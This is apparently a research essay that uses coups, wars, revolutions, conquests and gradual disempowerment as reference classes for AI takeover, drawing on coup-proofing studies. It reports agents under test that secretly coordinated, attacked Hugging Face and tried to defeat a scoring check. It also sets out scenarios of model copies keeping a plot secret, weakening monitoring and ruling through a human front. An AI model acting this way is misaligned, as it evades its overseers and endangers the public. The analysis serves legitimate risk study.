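Now suppose that the 20 are copies of the same model, so that their willingness to report comes from the same training. To use more invented numbers, there is a 90 per cent chance that training has left no copy willing to report, and a 10 per cent chance that each copy would report with probability 0.2. The average risk per copy is still 2 per cent. But the plot now stays secret with probability

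0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.90.

The difference grows with the size of the plot. A leak is practically certain with 1,000 potential allies who decide independently, but with 1,000 copies of the same AI, the chance of keeping the plot secret is still about 90 per cent.

The similarity between copies of a model could also help its developers. If they put some copies in realistic situations and offered them a part in a plot, they could learn a good deal about all the others from the response, whereas investigators learn much less about a general's colleagues from his loyalty. The test would fail if the model could recognise it as a test.

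All of this assumes that copies of an AI model would share a plan, which is disputed. Sceptics say that treating a billion copies of a future model as one agent repeats a familiar mistake about human institutions. Asking whether "the US military" could overthrow the government makes little sense, because its members would have to coordinate, which is the difficult part. Copies of a model would also have to agree on a plan, avoid detection and keep control afterwards.

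The usual reply is that copies of an AI system start with advantages no human group has had. They have the same weights and probably very similar values, developers can give millions of them the same further training at once, and a system with enough computing power can make more of them. Another reply is that the danger comes from one system that copies itself in order to seize power, rather than from many copies already working for different customers.

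Copies with identical weights may still have different aims, however. If one copy negotiates for a buyer and another for a seller, each may try to outbargain the other. A company may also instruct a copy to monitor the others and report them. Shared training makes it easier for copies to agree on a plan only if they care about something beyond their assigned tasks.

### The Hugging Face incident

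In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate. About 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators work for the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

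In some ways the agents behaved like an organisation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent out about a tenth of all assignments. Agents that accepted these often passed parts of the work to others. They developed conventions for telling one another to wait or stop. Some took part in experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. More than one model took part, so identical weights can't fully explain the cooperation.

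The agents were also disorganized, and the coordinator noted that too many of them were duplicating one another's work. A comment on the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* quotes a passage about an agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. The agents had found a general way to produce the answers to their tasks, but they mistakenly thought the scoring program would check how they had obtained them, and they spent days trying to defeat this check. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never put such a check in place. Agents with similar training might share mistakes as well as aims, and a plot based on a shared misunderstanding could fail everywhere at once.

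The attack was not a bid for power. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and the attack seems to have grown mainly out of attempts to learn how the scoring worked. This gave them a common purpose from the start, which AI systems in different jobs might not have. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the main message board, although many may not have found it. The evidence also has gaps. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

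Communication on this scale would be risky for a real plot. If a monitor had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of noticing each of 70,000 messages, it would miss all of them only about one time in a thousand. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, since a monitor that misses one disguised message will probably miss the next.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, compares the incident with cases of AI cheating from six months earlier and calls it "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In her scenario, agents first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They weaken the monitoring that might expose it, bring newer models into it, and gain control of the company's research as people hand over more of the work. If governments and armies depend on the same systems by then, the agents could seize hard power too. She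 thinks frontier agents will probably be able to set up such an operation within six months.

A commenter on Cotra's post wonders whether the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their task. They could have been doing that and seeking power too, because a system can gather power as a means to a narrow goal. But large steps remain in Cotra's scenario. The agents would have to keep a common aim for much longer than a few days, pass it on to new models and hide it from people looking for it. Cotra says the agents in July were not trying very hard to be sneaky. The incident is good evidence that many AI agents can organise themselves without permission, but much weaker evidence that they would agree on who should run a country.

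### Governing without people

A junta that has taken the capital still needs soldiers to keep order, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Forethought's account of AI-enabled coups starts from this dependence, which spreads power through society because even a dictator has to keep enough people willing to work for him.

According to Forethought, advanced AI would change this in three ways. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. And a few people could have sole access to AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. The first doesn't require an obvious plot. In one of Forethought's examples, an army rushes to buy AI-controlled robots because of tension with a rival state. The developers train the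 robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. In some circumstances the robots would carry out illegal orders, including orders that could enable a coup.

If such a coup succeeded, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little, because AI systems could do the work of anyone who refused. The new ruler could eventually replace even the people who had helped him. This would be a major difference from an ordinary junta, which needs cooperation that its opponents can withhold.

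The argument depends on how much AI can automate, because more thorough automation would make the aftermath less like that of a coup. Forethought's April 2025 report is about systems far more capable than those of the time, which would have to do physical as well as mental work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that this could fall below $1 as production grows, but says that matching people at every physical task would take significant technical progress. Claude's lead in a quarter of one company's research falls far short of running mines, ports and power stations. An AI system that took power before machines could do such work would have to keep people working, and a general strike could threaten the electricity and chips it ran on.

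A human ruler who replaces his soldiers with AI systems also comes to depend on the systems' loyalty instead of the soldiers'. Forethought notes that people might stage a coup with AI systems whose goals they had misunderstood, and that the coup might succeed until the systems seized power themselves. Niger's president had a similar problem in 2023, when the head of his own guard detained him. Other soldiers might have come to his rescue, but a ruler who had replaced all of his soldiers would have none to turn to.

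### Would people obey an AI?

A general who announces on television that he has taken over is a familiar kind of ruler. Generals have probably ruled his country before, and officers can guess how he will treat them. No country has had an openly non-human ruler, so there is no record of how people would react to one.

In the earlier calculation, an officer stayed in barracks if he put the coup's chance of success between 0.5 and 0.75. Suppose that an AI government would have little use for officers, so that joining it successfully is worth only 0.1 to him instead of 1, and that he values defending human rule at 3, compared with 1 for loyalty to the old government. He would then keep defending until he thought the AI system was about 99 per cent certain to win, and doing nothing would never be his best choice. An openly AI-led coup might therefore lose the bystanders that human plotters rely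 on.

Some officers might accept rule by an AI system because they despise their government, believe the system would run the country better than politicians do, or care only about keeping their families safe. But an AI system could avoid needing this acceptance by ruling through a person, since officials who would refuse an order from a machine might obey the same order from a minister. This is another reason the head of government would be an attractive target.

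A human front would work only while people believed in it, though, and a single leaked document might turn many bystanders into opponents. A human junta gains when everyone learns who is in charge, but an AI system might lose support if people learned that it was. It would have to hide its role until it no longer needed people's cooperation, which could take much longer than the few hours in which most coups are decided.

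### Chile as a test

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, pairs sudden AI takeover with the Chilean coup of 1973. In both, an established system quickly loses control to a powerful actor with conflicting objectives, and the loss is hard to prevent or reverse. Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36 to 44 per cent only six months before the coup, but the armed forces still turned on him. Chin acknowledges that the cases differ because humans carried out the whole coup. Chin suggests that an autonomous AI system might one day organise something similar through remote coordination, and that people would find it harder to stop if they had little warning or if the system gained power very fast.

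The comparison with Chile's coup works well for the speed of the event and for the weakness of an electoral mandate against people who control the weapons. It works less well for how the plotters gained the means to seize power. Chile's armed forces already had troops, bases and a chain of command, while an AI system would first have to obtain some equivalent, which may be the hardest part of a takeover.

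Chile is also a poor example of a takeover without warning, since American analysts had been discussing a possible coup for more than a year. The Chilean armed forces also weren't a single agent, which is what Chin considers the source of a sudden loss of control to be. General Prats was an obstacle until he resigned in August 1973, because a senior officer could refuse to go along. Whether an AI plot would include anyone who could refuse depends on how the dispute about copies is resolved.

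The dictatorship lasted 17 years and reportedly tortured tens of thousands of people and killed thousands. But it needed people to serve it throughout, and it did end. An AI system that could run an economy without people might never face the pressures that end such regimes.

Chin's detailed model of the AI case fits the comparison with Chile least well. It is based on a fictional scenario in which a superintelligent system creates biological weapons and builds drones, and which ends in human extinction. The system does not need to take over a working state or persuade anyone to stand aside. Chile can illustrate how a government might lose control, but it cannot support this scenario.

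The coup analogy is strongest where it concerns human institutions. A few positions can direct a large organisation, officials tend to obey whoever seems to hold the right office, and people who are uncertain often wait. An AI system could exploit all of this much as a general can, at least while its orders seemed to come from a person. The history of coups does not support the further claims that AI systems will gain authority over armed force, that many copies will keep to a common plan, or that they could govern without human workers. Each of these claims needs evidence from AI itself, and the last matters most for whether a takeover would continue after the confusion that made it possible had ended.

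## When would war, revolution, conquest or gradual takeover be the better comparison?

The comparison with coups fits an AI system that works inside human institutions, hides its plan and needs only a few control points. War would be a better comparison if AI systems had armed forces of their own, revolution if they pressed their demands openly, and conquest if they attacked from outside with much better technology. Gradual takeover would be a better comparison if they never seized anything because people had already handed them control.

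### War, and what comes after a coup

War is the better comparison if AI systems control resources they can fight with, such as territory, factories or weapons that people can't simply switch off. At present they run in data centres that companies own and governments could enter.

They could reach that position through a coup, since an AI system that had captured one country's government would be running a recognised state with regular forces. If that state then fought another, the Correlates of War rules, which exclude AI systems fighting on their own account, would count the conflict as an interstate war. The record of coups is therefore relevant to taking the first country, and the record of wars to what happens next:

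P(control of the world) = P(coup succeeds) × P(the captured state prevails over the others).

Coups succeed about half the time, and states that started wars after 1945 succeeded about a third of the time. Multiplying these rates gives about 17 per cent. The second factor is very uncertain because those states were mostly fighting one or two opponents for limited aims and seldom eliminated the loser as a state, while a bid to control the world would meet much wider resistance. A country with an enormous lead in AI might still prevail easily, as Forethought suggests, but if the leading countries were about level, the second factor could be close to zero.

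The AI system might also try to avoid a war by attempting a coup in each of the other countries that could stop it. If it needed to capture all nine nuclear-armed states and had an independent 50 per cent chance in each, it would succeed about 0.2 per cent of the time. But if all nine governments relied on copies of the same model, and whatever made one coup work made the others work too, its chance would be close to 50 per cent. The number of unrelated models governments use could therefore matter more than any historical rate.

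Barnett's argument for compromise is stronger after an AI system has taken over its first country. The system would then have a great deal to lose, and if other governments knew that it ran the state, they could count its forces and sign treaties with it. Goldstein's worries would still apply, especially if the captured state were growing stronger so quickly that its neighbours wanted to attack before it was too late.

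The main weakness of interstate wars as a reference class is that the record covers only human states, which share vulnerabilities. A state that invents a weapon it can't defend against has to worry that its rivals will copy it. An AI system that no longer needed human workers could poison the air without needing to protect itself from the same attack. We can't predict how such a conflict would go from the 23 wars in the post-1945 record.

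### Revolution

Revolution is the better comparison if many AI systems share a grievance and act on it openly. A revolution relies less on secrecy than a coup does and more on the number of participants. Barnett suggests that AI systems might unite against people if the law excluded them. The comparison is most useful for thinking about what AI systems might demand and what people could offer them.

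In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 major violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government or free a territory. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. They also found that, among campaigns that faced a crackdown, the nonviolent ones were six times as likely to succeed. On these figures, a peaceful mass campaign succeeds about as often as a coup, and an armed one about half as often.

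A nonviolent campaign by AI systems would probably be a strike. If they ran the hospitals, banks and power grids, and refused to continue until they had legal rights, they would have a lot of leverage. But human campaigns often win because large numbers of people join them and because soldiers and officials change sides. A soldier may refuse to shoot at a crowd that could include his cousin, but an engineer might feel no such reluctance about restoring last month's version of a model. The public might also see a million copies refusing to work as a single software fault. The 53 per cent success rate for human campaigns is therefore probably too high for AI systems that people can still replace, and could be too low for those they can't.

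The rates also leave out movements that the police broke up early, because the data include only major campaigns. Campaigners may choose peaceful methods where they already have better prospects, in which case nonviolence would explain only part of the gap. And success means achieving the campaign's aims, which for AI systems might fall well short of a takeover.

The class also depends on a lasting shared grievance, and there is little evidence that AI systems have one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, made no demands.

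### Conquest by a small expedition

Conquest is the better comparison if a small group attacks a society from outside and makes up for its size with better technology or skill. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three such cases to challenge the idea that taking over the world would require more power than everyone else has combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the Aztec emperor hostage and ruled the capital through him. This was much like a coup, but in 1520 the city rebelled and the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses. Cortés returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule, and took the city by force. The Spaniards later broke their treaties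 with these allies and ruled them too.

Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers in Peru when he ambushed the Inca emperor, who had agreed to meet him. Pizarro gave orders through the captive emperor for months, then killed him and ruled through puppet rulers. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. In several battles his enemies had more cannons.

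Kokotajlo argues that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region even if it has a tiny share of the world's resources, only moderately better technology and cunning, little knowledge of the place when it arrives, and serious quarrels in its own ranks. By analogy, an AI takeover might not require vastly better weapons or perfect unity among AI systems. He imagines a conflict in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers. Allies were crucial in Mexico, where they made up about 99 per cent of Cortés's final army.

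Barnett objected that disease was the main reason the American empires fell. Smallpox had killed an Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths led to a civil war. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had more immunity to Old World diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first cautioned that his lessons might hold only in "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed.

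He points out that disease did not help Afonso, and argues that even if it had cut the Aztecs' and Incas' strength by 90 per cent, they would still have been far stronger on paper than the invaders. Barnett replied that a society that loses 90 per cent of its people loses much more than 90 per cent of its power, because its chain of command collapses. Evidence about how other societies functioned after similar losses could help settle this disagreement. Barnett accepts that small groups with slight advantages have sometimes taken large areas, but denies that slight advantages are often enough by themselves.

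Another problem is counting the failures. Kokotajlo defends his choice of cases by saying that he predicted a third example would exist before he found Afonso. He also says that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success. But some expeditions failed badly. Pánfilo de Narváez, whose larger force Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast, later led several hundred men into Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico. The successful conquests show that a small force can win, but we can't estimate how often without a count of all such expeditions.

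### Gradual takeover

In a gradual takeover, control passes to AI systems without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

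AI could weaken citizens' influence over their government in several ways. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content. If AI systems staffed the police and army, fewer people could refuse an order. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the law, citizens might struggle to understand it. Competition would push firms and states in this direction, since those that kept people in charge might fall behind. None of this requires an AI system to seek power or coordinate with others.

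Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. In Venezuela, for example, the government had large oil revenues, and its presidents gradually removed most of the checks on their power. Hugo Chávez was elected president in 1998. A new constitution followed in 1999, and in 2004 his allies enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats. In 2009 voters abolished presidential term limits in a referendum. After the opposition won the legislature in 2015, the court blocked its laws, and in 2017 a new assembly loyal to Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, took over the legislature's powers.

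Venezuela also had an ordinary coup during this time. Officers removed Chávez in April 2002, but he returned to office within two days. Later that year, workers at the state oil company went on strike and output fell sharply. The government dismissed about 18,000 employees and restarted production with others. Chávez still needed people who were willing and able to do the strikers' jobs, but a state that ran on AI systems might not.

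Venezuela shows how a society can lose control through steps that look legal. But Chávez and Maduro wanted power and used it, so the comparison leaves out an important case, in which a society loses control even though nobody is trying to take it.

The record of self-coups has the same gap, but it comes closest to giving a success rate for this class. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, found 110 attempts by leaders to extend their time in office between 1945 and 2024, of which 87 (79 per cent) succeeded. Zhu's explanation is that these leaders controlled the state, could proceed slowly and often used methods that looked legal. All 14 attempts to remove term limits succeeded, but only one of four attempts to reject an election result did.

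These figures depend heavily on what counts as a self-coup. Zhu includes any leader who stays beyond the original limit, even if the change was legal and the leader left after one more term. Goldsmith's *Power Grabs from the Top* (2024) lists 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, counting only rapid, illegal power grabs and treating incremental takeovers separately. Chávez's referendum fits Zhu's definition but not Goldsmith's. Another dataset, described in the Milwaukee Independent, lists 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945 and also excludes changes made by constitutional means.

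Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including feedback that makes the trend worse but none that slows it, although people might organise against AI and governments might respond. He also thinks that people's expectations could cause a crisis before AI systems had much control, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Self-coups provide some support for each side. Mass protests in Venezuela in 2014 and 2017 did not restore the lost checks on executive power, but Argentina's Supreme Court unanimously stopped President Menem from seeking another term in 1999.

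It can also be hard to say when a gradual transfer becomes a takeover, since people may agree to every step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A ministry that could return to human staff within a month has not reached that point, however much of its work AI systems do. But people might not notice when they pass it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that in military systems, small losses of control might go unnoticed until people have already given up authority.

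The early steps of a gradual takeover could look like ordinary competition. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI agents. If those teams outperformed people working alone but their output drifted away from human values, important work could become less responsive to what people want even while humans still took part in it.

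### Which conditions fit which class

Some of the conditions that separate these classes are observable in advance.

| Class | Where AI holds force | How fast capabilities change | How many developers are level | How far institutions depend on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | Inside human armies and command networks | Faster than oversight can adapt | Few, or many governments use one model | Heavily at a few control points |
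| War | In its own territory or a state it controls | In jumps that upset the balance of power | Several, in rival states | Heavily in the captured state, less elsewhere |
| Revolution | Nowhere, or scattered among many systems | Slowly enough for a shared grievance to form | Many | Heavily, for everyday work |
| Conquest | In a small force with much better technology | Very fast | One is far ahead | Little |
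| Gradual takeover | Wherever people have chosen to put it | Steadily | Many, all under pressure to compete | Heavily, almost everywhere |

These are judgements about fit, and no study has tested them. The conditions can support different comparisons at the same time. A single developer might be far ahead, which suggests conquest, while its systems already work throughout the government, which suggests a coup. The conditions can also change. Years of gradual delegation could put AI systems in charge of an army's command network, making possible a coup that could then lead to a war.

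### Combining the classes

Someone who doesn't want to choose a single class can combine them. Give each class a weight *w* for how well it fits, so that the weights add up to 1, and multiply each weight by the class's success rate *r*. Then add the results:

P(success, given an attempt) = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ.

The table below does this for three invented sets of weights. One spreads the weight widely, one favours war, and one favours gradual takeover. Zhu's rate for self-coups is used as a stand-in for the rate of gradual takeover.

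| Class | Success rate | Source of rate | Mixed weights | War favoured | Gradual favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | 0.50 | Powell and Thyne | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| War, since 1945 | 0.33 | Lindley and Schildkraut | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Violent revolution | 0.26 | Stephan and Chenoweth | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Nonviolent revolution | 0.53 | Stephan and Chenoweth | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Self-coup | 0.79 | Zhu | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
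| **Combined** | | | **0.50** | **0.37** | **0.66** |

With the mixed weights, the sum is 0.200 + 0.066 + 0.026 + 0.053 + 0.158, or about 0.50. Favouring war reduces it to 0.37, and favouring gradual takeover raises it to 0.66. More extreme weights could produce anything from 0.26 to 0.79, the lowest and highest rates in the table. Nobody has a method for measuring the weights, so reasonable people could accept the same historical data and still disagree by this much.

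Conquest is missing because there is no success rate for it. If it got a weight of 0.2 and the mixed weights shrank in proportion, the other classes would contribute 0.40. The total would then be between 0.40, if such expeditions never succeed, and 0.60, if they always do.

The definition of success matters even more. In these datasets, success can mean holding a capital for a week, winning a war, achieving a campaign's aims or staying in office past a deadline, none of which amounts to control of the world. If a coup, self-coup or revolution captured only one country, and that country then had a one-in-three chance of prevailing over the others, the mixed total would fall from 0.50 to 0.21, assuming the rate for war stayed the same. All these figures also assume an attempt. A gradual takeover may not involve one, so it doesn't really belong in the formula, but leaving it out would ignore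 a possible route to the same result.

A single total also leaves out the differences that matter most for prevention. Two people could both give 0.50, one because she expects a secret plot in an army and the other because he expects a mixture of strikes, wars and slow delegation. The first would need to watch which AI systems can send orders to weapons and whether those systems share a model. The second would also need to watch how much of the government's revenue still comes from people's work, and whether ministries could still do their jobs with their AI systems switched off.

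## How do rulers guard against coups, and how well does it work?

A ruler can try to make officers less likely to attempt a coup, for example by paying them well. He can also try to make an attempt less likely to succeed, for example by stationing a second armed force near his palace. Political scientists call both kinds of measure coup-proofing. His risk of losing power to a coup depends on both the chance of an attempt and its chance of success, and a measure that reduces one can increase the other. In an invented example, officers attempt a coup in 4 per cent of years and half of the attempts succeed, so the annual risk is 2 per cent. A new palace guard that cuts the success rate to 35 per cent reduces the risk to 1.4 per cent. But if the army resents the guard so much that attempts rise to 6 per cent a year, the risk becomes 2.1 per cent, slightly higher than it was without the guard.

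| Measure | How it might discourage attempts | How it might defeat them | How it might backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterbalancing | Plotters expect armed resistance | The second force fights | The army resents its rival |
| Loyal appointments | Commanders have less wish to rebel | Key units stay loyal | Excluded groups gain a grievance |
| Rotation and purges | Officers have little time to build a following | Troops may not follow a new commander | Officers who expect dismissal act first |
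| Split commands and limited communication | Plotters struggle to recruit other units | Nobody can give orders to the whole army | Units cannot cooperate in war |
| Surveillance | Plotters fear exposure | Agents arrest the leaders in time | The security chief plots |
| Pay and privileges | Officers have more to lose | Little direct effect | A richer army may also be a stronger one |
| Law and professional norms | Officers think it wrong to seize power | Soldiers and officials refuse illegal orders | The army obeys a president's self-coup |

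### Three regimes that stopped having coups

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) is the classic account of how rulers guard against coups. Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and about half succeeded. By Quinlivan's count, Syria alone had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. But Hafez al-Asad, who took power in Syria in 1970, and Saddam Hussein, who took power in Iraq in 1979, were both still ruling when Quinlivan wrote, despite military defeats. He found five methods that their regimes shared with the Saudi royal family. All three regimes gave critical posts to people with special loyalties, kept a parallel army, ran several security agencies that watched the army and one another, trained regular officers in technical skills, and found the money to pay for these measures.

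The size of a ruler's community limits how far he can rely on special loyalties. Asad belonged to the Alawites, a religious community that made up about 12 per cent of Syrians. Men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4 per cent of the population. If every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, they would have numbered about 13.7 per 1,000 Syrians (0.12 × 0.114 × 1,000). The United States has slightly more than 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000 people, but a force that has to impose order in a conflict may need as many as 20, as in Northern Ireland. Saddam's tribe was only about 0.1 per cent of Iraqis. A group that small can fill the posts that matter most in a coup, but a large army has to include people the ruler trusts less.

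A parallel army makes a coup less dangerous to the ruler, even if it couldn't win a civil war against the regular army. It only has to be loyal enough, well armed enough and close enough to the capital to fight whatever units the plotters can bring there. But it can grow too large to recruit only from the group the ruler trusts. Iraq's Republican Guard had about one brigade when the war with Iran began in 1980 and later grew to 28. Saddam could no longer fill it with men from his home town of Tikrit, so it recruited more widely. After the Gulf War of 1991, the regime formed a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect itself from the Republican Guard.

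The security agencies that watch for plots can also attempt coups. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, then Iraq's only security chief, nearly overthrew the government. Iraq later had many agencies with overlapping duties. Quinlivan compares them to sellers of security competing for one demanding buyer, and this competition helps keep them loyal and active. They need to be active because a ruler can survive an idle army but not an idle secret police. Agents who have taken part in the regime's crimes also have little hope of changing sides.

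In 1984 Asad's parallel forces confronted each other. He had fallen ill the previous year and suspected that his brother Rifaat wanted to replace him. Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, whose four brigades were the largest force in Damascus. Asad brought in the Special Forces and part of an armoured division to reinforce the Republican Guard. The standoff lasted over a month, until the brothers met and Rifaat backed down. The threat had come from a force that Asad created to prevent coups, under a commander he had chosen for his loyalty, and Asad needed other such forces to contain it.

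Pay works differently, by making officers more content with the status quo. In the formula from Gassebner and colleagues, higher pay raises *S*, the value of the status quo, and so raises the chance of success that plotters need before they act. In the earlier example, raising *S* from 0 to 0.4 increases the required chance from 75 to 85 per cent. But a measure that satisfies generals may do little for captains. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) studied coups, public spending and officers' salaries in the Middle East and North Africa, and concluded that the best way to prevent coups depends on whether elite officers or lower-ranking combat officers are plotting, because their incentives and opportunities differ.

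### Keeping officers apart

President Diem of South Vietnam organised his army to guard against coups. *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge, 2016) describes how he sent orders directly from his palace to corps and division commanders, bypassing the defence ministry and the general staff. The airborne troops, marines and rangers each had a separate chain of command, so that if one turned against him he could call on the others. He moved commanders often, before their troops grew attached to them. His brother ran a secret party with so many informers on the generals' staffs that some generals hesitated to plan real operations.

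These arrangements made it hard for any single commander to take over the whole army. But generals could still agree to act together, and in November 1963 a group of them overthrew and killed Diem. Limiting communication might even help plotters once a coup is under way, because an isolated officer who hears on the radio that everyone has joined the junta cannot easily check whether it is true.

Purges and rotation also give officers a reason to stage a coup before they lose their posts. The president's reported plan to retire General Tchiani may have had this effect in Niger in 2023. This incentive could help explain the link Gassebner and colleagues found between purges and coups, although rulers may also purge officers because they already suspect a plot.

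### Why a second force helps

Quinlivan studied regimes that had survived, so his cases can show how their rulers tried to prevent coups but not whether these efforts saved them. Erica De Bruin, the political scientist whose data on coup deaths appeared earlier, also looked at failures. In *6+1 Questions*, an interview about her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin (2021) describes using more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to build a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. The dataset records who supervised each force and how it was staffed, equipped and deployed. These details help identify real counterweights to the army, since a palace guard does little to check the army's commander if it takes orders from him.

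De Bruin (2018) finds in *Preventing Coups d'état* that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the army with a second force, but that these rulers don't face fewer attempts.

A second force might defeat a coup by making it harder to organise, or because its own members choose to fight. Commanders in a unified army meet all the time without arousing suspicion, while the heads of separate forces rarely do, so plotters may have to act without knowing what the other force will do. De Bruin examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, she found that resistance, or the threat of it, mattered much more than problems of coordination.

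The members of a second force have good reason to resist a coup by the army. The ousted ruler might use them to fight his way back, so the new junta will want to weaken or disband them. The plotters can promise to leave the force alone, but nothing would oblige them to keep their word once they were in power. This is a commitment problem, which can also keep states from reaching a deal. In the officer's game, these soldiers may therefore lose their jobs even if they wait in barracks.

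One of De Bruin's cases is Kenya under President Moi. In August 1982, members of the air force tried to overthrow him. They seized the radio station in Nairobi and announced that they had taken over. The army stayed loyal and put down the coup attempt with help from the General Service Unit, a paramilitary police force.

If resistance is what matters, dividing the armed forces into more units helps only if some of those units expect to suffer under a junta. Niger's presidential guard had no reason to expect this in 2023, because its own commander was going to lead the junta.

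Matthews's estimates for presidential guards, described earlier, give a rough idea of how large the effect might be. In his figures, plotters' chance of success is about 0.84 if they capture the leader and 0.25 if they do not, and a guard roughly halves their chance of capturing him. If that is the guard's only effect, their overall chance of success is

- without a guard: 0.556 × 0.84 + 0.444 × 0.25 ≈ 0.58
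- with a guard: 0.281 × 0.84 + 0.719 × 0.25 ≈ 0.42.

A drop from 58 to 42 per cent would be valuable to a ruler, but it would fall far short of complete protection. The calculation covers only one kind of counterweight, and the earlier doubts about Matthews's figures apply to it too.

### When a new force provokes the army

De Bruin also found that creating a new security force raises the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. Officers may resent losing money and status to a rival. They may also expect a coup to be harder once the new force is trained and armed, and so act at once.

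The risk of a coup may depend on the kind of counterweight a ruler creates. De Bruin compared four rulers who created new counterweights in the 1960s and early 1970s. Kwame Nkrumah set up a presidential guard in Ghana and Modibo Keita a popular militia in Mali, and soldiers overthrew both. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created paramilitary police forces and stayed in power. In her statistical analysis, the risk of a coup attempt was higher in the year after a ruler created a militia or intelligence service, while new presidential guards and militarised police showed no statistically significant relationship with attempts.

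Ghana fits this pattern badly, since Nkrumah's new force was a guard. A result that isn't statistically significant can also mean there were too few cases to detect an effect. And the four rulers differed in much more than the type of force they created. Castro's army, for example, grew out of his own revolutionary movement, while Nkrumah inherited a colonial one.

A counterweight that resists a coup can make it fail, but can also start a civil war. De Bruin finds that coup attempts don't usually lead to civil war, but are more likely to when an armed counterweight exists. She contrasts two coups in the Dominican Republic. In September 1963 officers overthrew the elected president, Juan Bosch, without bloodshed. In April 1965 other officers tried to bring him back, and the attempt became a civil war. An elite force under Elías Wessin y Wessin, which the Trujillo dictatorship had created as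 a check on the other services, had supported the 1963 coup but fought the rebels in 1965. The rebels armed civilians, and American troops landed within days.

Coup-proofing can encourage rebellion in another way. Powell (2017), who helped compile the coup dataset used earlier, argues that leaders who fear a coup are reluctant to send their protective forces away from the capital, which leaves rebels elsewhere with less to fear. He therefore expects coup-proofing to lead to civil conflict mainly where the threat of a coup is serious.

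Soldiers can also bring down a dictator without attempting a coup, by failing to defend him against an uprising or rebellion, as Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*. In Syria, officers never overthrew the Asad family's regime in its more than fifty years of rule, but rebels took Damascus in December 2024 after an offensive of less than two weeks, during which much of the army stopped fighting.

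### Cause, effect and measurement

Rulers who expect a coup have the most reason to guard against one, and Powell cites a growing body of research showing that vulnerable leaders do coup-proof more. This can make a useful measure look harmful. Suppose the annual risk of a coup is 10 per cent in 100 countries and 1 per cent in another 100, and that counterbalancing halves the risk. If 80 rulers in the first group and 20 in the second use it, the average risk is 4.1 per cent in countries with counterbalancing and 2.8 per cent in countries without it.

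| | Dangerous countries | Safe countries | Expected coups a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers who counterbalance | 80 at 5% | 20 at 0.5% | 4.1 |
| Rulers who do not | 20 at 10% | 80 at 1% | 2.8 |

Counterbalancing halves the risk, but someone who simply compared the rows, which have 100 rulers each, would conclude that it raises the risk by almost half.

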